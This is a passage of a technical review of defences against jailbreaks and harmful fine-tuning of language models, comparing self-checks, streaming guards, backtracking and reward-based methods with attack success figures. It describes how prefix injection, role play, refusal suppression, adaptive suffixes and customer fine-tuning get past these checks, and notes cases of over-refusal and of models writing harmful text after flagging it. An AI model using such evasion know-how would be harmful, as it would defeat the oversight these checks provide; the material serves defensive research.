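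Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning more directly by training a model to answer a question in the same form about something unrelated, such as whether a request concerns sport, and then asking it about harm. If it judged harm accurately, that would mean it had mainly needed practice with the format. Researchers could also leave all requests about weapons out of the harmfulness training and test whether the model still labelled them harmful.

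### Why the verdicts might survive the customer's fine-tuning

A customer's harmful examples teach the model to comply immediately after a harmful request, which directly counteracts its refusals. In Jiang and Pan's standard attack, however, the customer's file never contains the harmfulness question, so it doesn't directly teach the model to answer "harmless".

Experiments on safety prompts suggest this could matter. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and then gave it direct harmful requests. With a minimal prompt format during both fine-tuning and testing, the ASR rose from 2.75% to 11.0%. Adding a safety prompt only for the test reduced it to 1.1%. When they also used the safety prompt during fine-tuning, the ASR was 18.1%.

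The fine-tuning therefore did the most damage in the context where it took place. A safety prompt that the model had not seen during fine-tuning kept much of its effect. A harmfulness question may also hold up better if it is kept out of the fine-tuning.

The separation can only protect an ability that the model already has. In the untrained version of Jiang and Pan's experiment, the customer's file did not contain the question either, and the verdicts were poor. The separation also does little to protect refusals when the file contains harmful examples. Jiang and Pan tested Lyu and colleagues' method on LLaMA-2-7B with the news task, and 77.8% of prefix-injected requests succeeded, compared with 79.7% after ordinary safety tuning alone.

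A simpler explanation is that the provider's training was much more extensive than the customer's attack. For LLaMA-2-7B, the provider went through its data 20 times, with a learning rate (the setting that controls how much each update changes the weights) 50 times the customer's. If each pass covered the examples for both the first check and the later ones, the provider made about 40,000 updates, compared with 2,000 in the customer's fine-tuning.

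Jiang and Pan's training worked well with only five passes for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and three for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the number of passes was not decisive. An attacker who knew the question could remove the other possible source of protection by adding the question to the training file with the wrong verdicts.

### Results on other models

The table shows the ASR after the attack without any defence and with MetaDefense. The first three rows are averages over three customer tasks: film reviews, news stories and school mathematics. The last row covers only the news task.

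| Model | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 78.8% → 1.0% | 82.0% → 1.7% | 78.3% → 7.2% | 78.7% → 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.0% → 0.1% | 69.4% → 2.0% | 66.0% → 0.5% | 65.3% → 11.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.4% → 0.1% | 75.9% → 9.1% | 73.7% → 1.5% | 69.3% → 4.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 67.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 0.1% | 72.9% → 0.3% | 66.9% → 2.8% |

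The hardest template varied by model. The one that got past the model most often was role play for LLaMA-2-7B, prefix injection for LLaMA-3.2, and refusal suppression for the other two. A provider therefore can't assume that a disguise that fails against one model will fail against another.

The attack's success rate also varied with the customer's ordinary task. Prefix injection succeeded against LLaMA-3.2 14.4% of the time when the rest of the file contained film reviews, but only 5.0% of the time when it contained mathematics. Against LLaMA-2-7B, it succeeded less often with film reviews (0.5%) than with mathematics (4.5%). Each experiment was run only once, so it is unclear whether these differences would recur.

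Qwen's difficulty with refusal suppression may be related to one of the template's rules, which forbids negative sentences about the subject of the request. "Harmful" is arguably such a statement, so a model that followed the rule when answering the harmfulness question would lean towards "harmless". Jiang and Pan did not test this.

The separate LLM-Classifier, which the customer's fine-tuning does not change, let through less than 1% of requests in both of the weakest cases, Qwen with refusal suppression and LLaMA-3.2 with prefix injection. This result fits the idea that the attack damaged some of the self-check's verdicts, although the two methods differ in other ways.

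Even in its weakest cases, MetaDefense did much better than the other single-model defences, whose lowest ASR was 40.3% for Qwen with refusal suppression and 49.4% for LLaMA-3.2 with prefix injection. Adding Llama Guard to Booster gave ASRs of 37.0% and 26.2% in these two cases, but required running a second model.

Jiang and Pan also tried the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fine-tuning attack had raised the model's ASR from 15% to 54%. With MetaDefense, the ASR after the same attack was 1.5%, and accuracy on the news task was the same as without MetaDefense. This is evidence that the method can work on a commercial aligned model, but the experiment again did not test asking the question without the training.

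The training lowered accuracy in mathematics, a loss that average task accuracy partly hides. With direct requests in the customer's file, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 18.9% to 14.6%. A gain on news stories offset much of that loss in the average. Accuracy in mathematics also fell by 4.7 points for Qwen and 4.1 for LLaMA-3.2.

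The check flagged no mathematics problems for LLaMA-2-7B, so mistaken blocking before the response cannot explain that model's loss. Ordinary safety tuning reduced the three models' mathematics scores even more, by 5.1, 12.7 and 7.9 points, so any extra training of this kind may cause some loss.

### Errors by template

Jiang and Pan also separately measured the first check's errors on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the check labelled harmless, by template and by the customer's ordinary task.

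| Customer's task | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.8% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| News stories | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 5.5% |

The check missed direct requests least often, as one would expect, since they were the only kind it was trained on. It missed role-play requests most often with every task, but still caught at least 92% of them.

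Averaged over the three tasks, these rates are 1.4%, 3.2%, 7.5% and 4.6%. For all four templates, they match the ASR that Jiang and Pan report for the first check alone, to one decimal place. Jiang and Pan may have counted every request that the check missed as a successful attack, in which case these ASR figures somewhat overstate how often harmful text would reach the user. The figures would also match if the model had complied with every missed request, but that seems unlikely, because even the undefended model's outputs counted as harmful only about 80% of the time.

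The false positive rate was zero for news stories and mathematics problems. For film reviews it was 1.38% after the role-play attack and 0.23% after the other attacks.

A small false positive rate can still matter when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, all of them using role play, and the rest are film reviews. The check would catch 92 harmful requests and block about 137 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. At a false positive rate of 0.23%, it would block about 23 harmless ones.

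The check flagged almost none of the film reviews, news stories and mathematics problems. It would probably have flagged many of them if training had only taught it to flag anything unlike an Alpaca instruction. But these texts are easy to recognise as harmless, so the results are little evidence of how the check handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Comparison with untrained self-correction

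Jiang and Pan also compared MetaDefense with Checking-as-Context (CaC), a method that needs no training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced CaC in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*. The model answers a request, reviews its own answer, and then writes a new answer with the review in its context. The user receives the new answer.

CaC worked well on models that had not gone through a fine-tuning attack. It reduced the success rate of GCG's adversarial suffixes against Vicuna-7B from 95% to 1%, and that of AutoDAN's fluent prompts from 91% to 29%. No attack in the test succeeded against LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Wang and colleagues report that the models nearly always reviewed their own answers accurately.

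It did far worse in Jiang and Pan's experiment on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, after the customer had fine-tuned the model on news stories and harmful examples:

| Defence | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 20.7% | 41.4% | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| CaC | 29.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaDefense | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 13.3% |

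CaC nearly halved the success of direct requests but had almost no effect on role play. The comparison with and without training used a base model, a limitation this experiment partly addresses because Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct is an aligned model. The result suggests that an aligned model's untrained self-examination also offers little protection after a fine-tuning attack.

However, CaC and MetaDefense differ in more than training. CaC judges a finished answer, while MetaDefense mostly stops requests before the answer begins. CaC also relies on the model to act on its verdict, so it would fail if the attacked model correctly judged its answer harmful and then wrote another harmful one. In MetaDefense, software blocks the request as soon as the verdict is "harmful".

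The model's small size may have made this worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests on social bias, a model with 1.8 billion parameters could not correct its answers even when given accurate reviews of them. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct is not much larger, though it is newer. Jiang and Pan report only the final success rates, so it is unclear whether CaC failed because the model misjudged its answers or because it could not improve them. Withholding every answer that the model judged harmful in its review would have shown how good its untrained judgements were.

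## Repeating the check while the response is written

A check on the request can catch only the harm that the request reveals. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for synthesis. Blocking the question would be over-refusal. Harm can also enter through text the user didn't write, such as a web page with hidden instructions that the model reads during a task. In both cases, the response may be the first clear sign of harm. Checking the response can also help with disguised requests, since Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal that PAIR suppresses in the request reappears in the response.

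A check on the finished response covers the whole text, but chatbots usually display text as they write it. If the provider relies on this check alone, it must either make the user wait for the whole response or show unchecked text. Checking partial responses is a compromise, and stopping a response early also saves the computation needed to write the rest.

### How the later checks work

To train the later checks, Jiang and Pan cut each response in their data at a random token and insert "Is this response harmful or harmless? It is 100%", followed by the verdict and the rest of the response. This verdict describes the response instead of the request, so a refusal to explain bomb-making is labelled "harmless" even though the first check labels the request "harmful".

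When the model is running, the software decides after each check how many tokens to generate before the next one:

$$k = \gamma \cdot P(\text{harmless})$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the longest possible gap between checks. With $\gamma = 32$, a probability of 0.95 gives a gap of about 30 tokens (30.4), and a probability of 0.55 gives a gap of about 18 (17.6). A 200-token response would get 6 checks with 30-token gaps and 11 with 18-token gaps. The first gap depends on the verdict about the request.

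The model continues only while "harmless" is more likely than "harmful", so the gap between checks stays between 16 and 32 tokens if those two words share nearly all the probability. However, the formula doesn't normalise the probability of "harmless" over the two words. If the model gave "harmless" 0.03, "harmful" 0.01 and the rest to other words, the next check would come after about one token. Checks therefore also become more frequent when the model is not really answering the question.

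One weakness is that the published procedure doesn't run a check when the response ends. A response that finishes before the first scheduled check gets none of the later checks, and the last part of a longer response also goes unchecked. Adding a check at the end would fix this with little extra computation.

A language model can repeat the check without reprocessing the earlier text, because it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. It reuses this key-value cache when it processes later tokens. For each check, the software feeds in only the question, reads the verdict, and resumes the response from the cache as it was before the question. Suppose a request has 300 tokens, the question has 15, and the software makes ten checks, one after every 30 tokens of the response. With the cache, the checks require processing 150 tokens of questions; without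 it, they would also require processing 4,650 tokens of earlier text.

### What the later checks add

Jiang and Pan tested each kind of check alone on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the ASR after the fine-tuning attack, averaged over the three customer tasks.

| Checks | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
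| First check only | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Later checks only | 25.1% | 10.4% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

The later checks are useful on their own but add little to the first one. Used alone, they cut the ASR under role play by more than half. If they had stopped the same share of the requests that the first check missed, the combined ASR would have been about 3%, but it was 7.2%. The two checks apparently tend to miss the same requests. This is plausible because the same model answers both questions, and its input still includes the disguised request when it judges the response. Phute and colleagues' check avoids this by leaving out the request.

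The later checks may be weaker partly because the beginning of a response is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues point out that "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Yet the training data label every randomly cut beginning of a harmful response "harmful", even if it is a single word. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, criticise this kind of labelling because it marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful response starts with them. The training data for the later checks also contain three "harmless" verdicts for every "harmful" one, while the first check's data are balanced.

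The way the experiment counts successful attacks may matter too. When a later check stops a response, the software returns the text written so far, followed by a safety reminder. If the judge rates that text harmful, the attack counts as a success even though the check worked.

The experiment also did not test harmless requests that receive harmful responses, where a later check should help most. Every attack used a request that was harmful from the start, and no training example had this combination. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would handle the pesticide question.

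Jiang and Pan also did not report a false positive rate for the later checks. Each repeated check is another chance to stop a harmless response by mistake. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of error, six checks would stop 3% of harmless responses and forty would stop 18%. Mistaken stops could explain some of the accuracy lost in mathematics, the one customer task that called for long answers, although the training itself may have caused the loss.

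### Memory and time

Using LLaMA-2-7B for both jobs took 26.3 GB of memory, compared with 52.6 GB when Jiang and Pan added a second model of similar size. A harmful request with refusal suppression took 0.56 seconds on average, compared with 3.38 seconds without a defence, mainly because the first check usually ended the exchange before the model wrote anything. A mathematics problem took 3.67 seconds with the checks and 3.52 seconds without a defence. It took 3.62 seconds with ordinary safety tuning and no checks, so the checks may have added only about 0.05 seconds.

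Smaller values of $\gamma$ lowered the attack success rate and shortened harmful exchanges, but slowed down the mathematics. The researchers suggest a value between 16 and 64.

The memory saving matters less if the second model is small. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* has 0.8 billion parameters, which take up about 1.6 GB at two bytes each. It scores every token of a response. Its average F1 score on six English benchmarks matched those of guard models five to ten times its size that read the complete response. When it monitored 64 responses at once, it took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response. A customer's fine-tuning of the model that writes the response would not change the guard model's verdicts.

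### Text the user has already seen

Stopping a response does not remove the text the user has already seen. In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), another guard that scores each token, a response offered euphemistic ways to ridicule someone. The risk score passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four of the suggestions. MetaDefense checks about every 30 tokens, so it can expose roughly 30 tokens of harmful text even if the next verdict is correct, and more if that verdict is wrong.

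A provider can reduce the exposure by holding text back until a check has covered it. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) judges each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and a buffer releases only sentences that have passed, so the user sees text slightly after the model writes it. MetaDefense could do the same by holding back everything since the last check, which is at most 32 tokens with $\gamma = 32$. Holding text back this way would not help when the harm becomes clear only several sentences after it began.

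### Going back instead of stopping

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns to produce a special reset token when its response has become unsafe, and then to start again, without a question from the software. The software discards everything before the token.

The researchers made training examples by cutting unsafe responses at random points until a guard model judged the opening unsafe. They trained the model to follow such an opening with the reset token and a safe response, but not to write the opening itself. After this step alone, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its responses to harmful requests. They next trained it on pairs of responses to prefer resetting after an unsafe opening and not resetting after a safe one. The reset rate rose to 49.9%, and 1.5% of responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained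 on the same data without resets.

Many of those resets were unnecessary. In one example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful token on harmful requests, but ordinary requests rarely triggered a reset.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the model with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the response, and with an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack searches for a suffix that both makes the model produce harmful text and suppresses the reset token.

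| Attack on Llama-3-8B | ASR without resets | ASR with resets | Responses reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

In the AutoDAN row, only 15.5% of responses had no reset, yet 37% of attacks succeeded, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reported harm by resetting and then wrote something harmful anyway. Zhang and colleagues mention that software could return a fixed refusal at every reset, which would have kept the ASR at or below 15.5%.

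Resets did not protect well against a fine-tuning attack. When Jiang and Pan tested the method on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with the news task, 13.7% of direct requests succeeded, as did 42.9% of those with prefix injection, 63.5% with role play and 61.4% with refusal suppression. MetaDefense's highest rate in the same test was 13.3%. Jiang and Pan attribute the difference to MetaDefense's explicit question. The customer's file may also weaken resets more directly, because its harmful responses run to the end without a reset, so every token in them trains the model not to reset there. But MetaDefense also used its first check, so the comparison does not show how well its later checks would have worked alone.

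*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that restarting a response from scratch is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is the problem. Its model can go back to any point and replace only what follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to remove.

Software can also do the backtracking. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) take a model with no extra training and ask it every 32 tokens whether its text so far is harmless or harmful. If the model gives "harmful" the higher probability, the software returns to the last point that passed the check and generates again from there. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 89.7% to 5.6% for its base version.

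The second result indicates that at least one base model can judge its own partial responses without training on the question. This makes it more likely that the fine-tuning attack in Jiang and Pan's experiment, which was absent here, caused much of the untrained LLaMA-2-7B's poor judgement. However, Llama-3.1 is a newer model and may simply be better at the task.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a separate guard to check each completed claim, which usually ends at a full stop or a new line. The software erases a flagged claim and has the model try again, keeping the cache for the claims that passed. The researchers also derive an upper limit on risk, which holds with a chosen probability. Since they define risk by the guard's own score, the limit does not cover harm the guard fails to detect.

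### Judging at the right moment

Checks during writing can work better than a check at the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that models sometimes add a disclaimer after writing something harmful. At a random 20% of tokens, their method, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to the partial response and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". On Qwen2.5-7B before any extra training, the reading that most strongly indicated harm during writing separated harmful from harmless responses much better than a reading at the end. The signal was strongest just after the harmful text and then faded.

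With some extra training for the judging copy of the model, SafeProbing stopped an average of 95.1% of jailbreak attempts on Qwen, compared with 80.1% for *LLM Self Defense*. This is much better than the result of MetaDefense's later checks alone, but SafeProbing checks about every five tokens and was not tested against a fine-tuning attack. The judging copy is also separate from the copy that writes the response, so a customer's fine-tuning need not affect it.

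A guard that checks the response as it is written may still base its judgement on the request. To test for this, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. Their first version of the guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never only the safe one. On the harmful responses, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it had few examples from which to learn to wait for the harm to begin. Adding matched pairs to the training data raised its average F1 score on the six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

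MetaDefense's data make this shortcut harder to learn, because half of the harmful requests come with refusals labelled "harmless". A model could still learn to flag any answer to a harmful request that does not sound like a refusal, without judging what the answer contains.

Some newer methods deliberately raise the alarm before harm appears. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. For a request $x$ and the response so far $y_{\le t}$, they have four models write four continuations each, and average the scores a safety judge gives the completed responses:

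$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O\left(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is a continuation and $O$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1. If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is their average, 0.75. "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high value even though it contains no instructions yet, while "The" usually gets a low one.

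The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses before the end of the first harmful sentence and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard trained to find the point where harm begins, flagged 89.9% that early and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless responses to alarming requests, and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6%. But in 91% of the unsafe responses the first sentence was already harmful, so the test barely covers answers that turn harmful later.

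Other researchers look for early signs of harm in the activations of the model that writes the response. After a single token, the predictor in *ForeSight* (2026) estimates whether the final response will be harmful. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) estimates whether harmful text is about to begin.

An early alarm is a mistake if the response never becomes harmful. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards that cannot see the rest of a response tend to block sensitive but harmless text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared where guards intervened with where people had marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and found that two guards trained on token labels, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to intervene too early. Tests that contain only unsafe responses reward early intervention. Pairs of safe and unsafe responses, like those of Lenin and colleagues, test forecasting better, because a guard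 that only recognises a suspicious request will also flag the safe response.

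## Other ways to train and use the judgement

In MetaDefense, software inserts a question, the model answers it, and the software acts on the verdict. Other methods place the judgement at the end of the response, in a second copy of the model, in training, or in reasoning hidden from the user. Some train the model only to give a verdict, while others train it to behave in line with the verdict.

### A tag after every response

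In *Self-Guard*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models to end every response with a tag that labels it harmful or harmless. (The 2026 steering method has the same name but is unrelated.) Software reads the tag, then either shows the response without it or replaces the response with a fixed message. The tag adds only a few tokens, whereas *LLM Self Defense* needs a second prompt.

The training has two stages. The first teaches the model to distinguish harmful from harmless text, using 7,000 online comments, half with the highest toxicity scores and half with a score of zero. A language model wrote a reason for each label, and the model being trained learns to give the reason and then the label. The second stage teaches the habit of tagging, using 447 harmful and 447 harmless questions, each with an answer and the correct tag.

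The training questions contained no attack templates. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the models on 200 harmful questions, asked both directly and in nine templates. The average attack success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.2% for Vicuna-v1.1 and from 57.8% to 7.2% for Vicuna-v1.5. In most of the remaining "successes", the model had given a harmless response and correctly tagged it as harmless.

The models never wrote a tag without the second stage. When only the first stage was removed, the attack success rate was 9.8% for Vicuna-v1.1 and 18.9% for Vicuna-v1.5, so the 894 tagged answers accounted for most of the reduction.

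The method did much worse on a broader test, which combined 666 jailbreak prompts from the internet with questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The ASR fell only from 56% to 38% for Vicuna-v1.1 and from 45% to 29% for Vicuna-v1.5. Many of the misses were requests for financial, legal or health advice, which broke the rules without being obviously harmful. When the researchers added examples on such topics to the first stage, the ASR fell to 8.6% and 10.0%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on which kinds of content are labelled harmful in the training data.

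Self-Guard's second stage trains the model to answer harmful questions in full and relies on the tag to block the answers. This may explain why LLaMA-2-Chat refused fewer harmless requests after the training, but it also means that if the model wrongly tags a harmful answer as harmless, the user receives an answer that the training encouraged. To make the tag harder to attack, the researchers replaced its two words with secret codes such as 1234 and 5678. The ASR barely changed, but they did not test the codes against an attack aimed at the tag.

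### Checking while the model answers

Because Self-Guard's tag comes last, software has to hold back the whole response until the model finishes. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this wait by sending the request to two copies of a model at the same time, one to answer it and the other to check it for harm. The software holds back the answer until the checking copy outputs "No", meaning it found nothing harmful, and then releases the text as the other copy writes it. An early version of the paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024), reported only manual tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

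The later paper compares two prompts for the checking copy. The direct prompt tells it to quote any part of the request that might violate its safety policies. The intent prompt tells it to summarise the request's true intent in one sentence before judging, and includes two worked examples. The table gives the average ASR over ten kinds of attack. "Check alone" counts every attack that the checking copy let through, even if the answering copy would have refused it.

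| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 65% | 32% |
| Check alone, direct prompt | 88% | 7% |
| Check alone, intent prompt | 32% | 15% |
| Refusals and check, direct prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Refusals and check, intent prompt | 24% | 9% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 let through more attacks as a judge than it complied with when answering, which is the reverse of the judgement-generation gap. The intent prompt made GPT-3.5 a much better judge, but GPT-4 did somewhat better with the direct prompt. For nine of the ten attacks, the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the rates that include refusals are approximate.

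In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, over 95% of ordinary requests had no extra delay. For GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, the figure was about 80%, probably because the model had to write a summary before its verdict. This speed requires extra computation, because the answering copy may have written much of a response before the software discards it. MetaDefense's first check, by contrast, stops a harmful request before any response begins.

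Running GPT-4 as a judge is expensive, so the researchers also trained a cheaper one. They collected GPT-4's answers to both prompts for 38,961 requests from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful responses, and trained Llama-2-7B on 80% of them. The tuned checks delayed ordinary requests by an average of at most about 0.01 seconds. When the tuned model protected GPT-4, the ASR was 11% with the direct prompt and 9% with the intent prompt, compared with 5% for GPT-4's own best check.

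The choice of prompt still mattered after training. DrAttack splits a harmful request into pieces and replaces some words with harmless ones. When the target was GPT-3.5, the check trained on the direct prompt missed 78% of these attacks and the one trained on the intent prompt missed 18%. Both did poorly on harmful requests in Bengali, missing 75% and 58% respectively, as one might expect from English training data.

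A provider could use the original model as the checking copy even when a customer has fine-tuned the answering copy, so that the customer's fine-tuning would not affect the verdicts. However, *SelfDefend*'s main tests did not include a fine-tuning attack, and the provider would lose the memory saving of using one model for both jobs.

### Using verdicts as a training reward

*SDGO* uses the model's judgement only during training. The model answers requests and judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the answers it judges favorably more likely. The trained model should refuse harmful requests without a check when it runs.

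For each request, the model writes eight responses. It then reads the request with each response and gives verdicts on both, which determine a base reward:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

With these rewards alone, the model could do well by refusing everything, so it also judges whether each response is appropriate. If it labels a response harmless but inappropriate, the reward changes sign. Refusing a harmless request without good reason counts as inappropriate, so it gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. To count as appropriate, a response to a harmful request must clearly refuse and contain nothing that would help with the request.

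The training compares the eight rewards $s_i$ with each other:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is their average and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) Suppose two responses refuse a harmful request and earn 1, while six comply and earn −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each refusal gets 1.73 and each compliant response gets −0.58. Training then makes refusals more likely.

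Training ran for three rounds of 2,000 prompts each. The harmful prompts included the AutoDAN, ReNeLLM, DeepInception and CodeAttack attacks. Harmless requests also appeared inside the same attacks, which discourages the model from refusing a template whatever it contains. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
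|---|---|---|
| The four attacks seen in training | 34% → 0% | 81% → 0% |
| ReNeLLM, requests from a new dataset | 48% → 0% | 80% → 1% |
| CodeAttack, requests from a new dataset | 57% → 0% | 72% → 5% |
| PAIR, unseen | 6% → 0% | 32% → 4% |
| GPTFuzzer, unseen | 0% → 0% | 20% → 0% |

The judgement-generation gap also disappeared on the first test, falling from 62% of the prompts to none for Qwen.

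The evidence from unseen attacks is weaker. Each attack had only 50 prompts, and Llama resisted nearly all of them before training. Ordinary safety tuning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses also reduced Qwen's ASR to 10% for PAIR and 0% for GPTFuzzer, so SDGO's advantage on unseen attacks is only three prompts. Its advantage in over-refusal is clearer. Qwen refused 2% of XSTest's harmless requests before training, 6% after SDGO and 17% after ordinary safety tuning.

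### When the rewarded verdict is wrong

*SDGO* did not test the effect of wrong verdicts, but it can be worked out from the reward rules. The table assumes that the model follows the instructions for judging what is appropriate.

| Actual request | Verdict on the request | Reward for refusing | Reward for a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | −0.5 | −0.5 if it labels the answer harmful, 0.5 if harmless |
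| Harmless | Harmless | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 1 | −1 |

If the model misjudges a harmless request as harmful, training rewards it for refusing and so teaches over-refusal. If it misjudges a harmful request as harmless but still recognises the harmful answer, refusing and complying receive the same penalty, so training favours neither. The worst case is a disguise that hides the harm in both the request and the answer, because training then rewards the model for complying and penalises it for refusing. CodeAttack could plausibly have this effect on a model that judges programs poorly.

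The smaller rewards for requests labelled harmless do not reliably limit this damage. If all eight responses get the same verdict on the request, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 produce the same values of $\tilde{A}_i$ as rewards of 1 and −1. A mistaken verdict can then influence training as strongly as a correct one.

The model's verdicts can also change during training, since each round uses the latest version as the judge. If the judge got worse, the reward alone would not show it. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the final responses, and the reported results suggest that the model's judgement did not get much worse. The method may depend on starting with a model whose verdicts are mostly right.

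A further experiment tested whether improving a model's harmfulness judgements also improves its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 2,520 harmful requests paired with harmfulness questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training did little to make the model act on its judgements. It reduced the original model's ASR only from 51% to 46%, and success against CodeAttack rose from 72% to 80%.

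After SDGO, the same fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 3% to 0%, which the researchers interpret as evidence that SDGO had linked judgement to behaviour. But only about eight of the 300 attacks succeeded before this fine-tuning, so there was little room for improvement. Also, all the added examples concerned harmful requests, so the fine-tuning may have made the model more cautious in general.

Putting the protection into the model's behaviour has a drawback for providers who offer fine-tuning. If training on a customer's harmful examples undoes the refusals, no software check remains to stop a harmful response. *SDGO*'s experiments did not include such an attack.

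### Drafting an answer before judging it

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train a model to judge a draft of its answer before it replies, a method they call "Answer-Then-Check". In reasoning that the provider can hide, the model first writes a summary of one to five sentences of the answer it would give. It then compares the summary with safety policies and either answers or refuses.

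The idea is that a disguise may hide the purpose of a request but not the content of the answer. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR suppresses the harmfulness signal in the request but not in the response. The method needs only a short draft, whereas a check on the finished response needs the whole answer.

The training data contain about 80,000 examples, of which 44% are harmful. Most aligned models would refuse to write harmful answers, so the researchers used a model without safety training. Other models summarised the answers and explained which policy each one violated. More than half of the harmless examples imitate the style of a jailbreak, which should help the model learn that an odd format is not itself a sign of harm.

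The researchers trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning. They also tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter on the original models' responses. The table shows the average ASR over direct requests and seven sets of attack prompts, measured with a separate classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour. It also shows how many of XSTest's harmless requests the models refused.

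| Defence | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest refusals, Llama | XSTest refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 47.0% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.9% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Supervised version | 4.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The supervised version was trained on examples of PAIR but not of TAP, a related attack that searches through many variations of a prompt. TAP's success rate against Llama still fell from 50% to 11%. A version trained on 63,000 examples from one jailbreak dataset also did better than a model given ordinary safety tuning on 262,000 examples from the same dataset, so the drafting and checking seem to help beyond the choice of training data.

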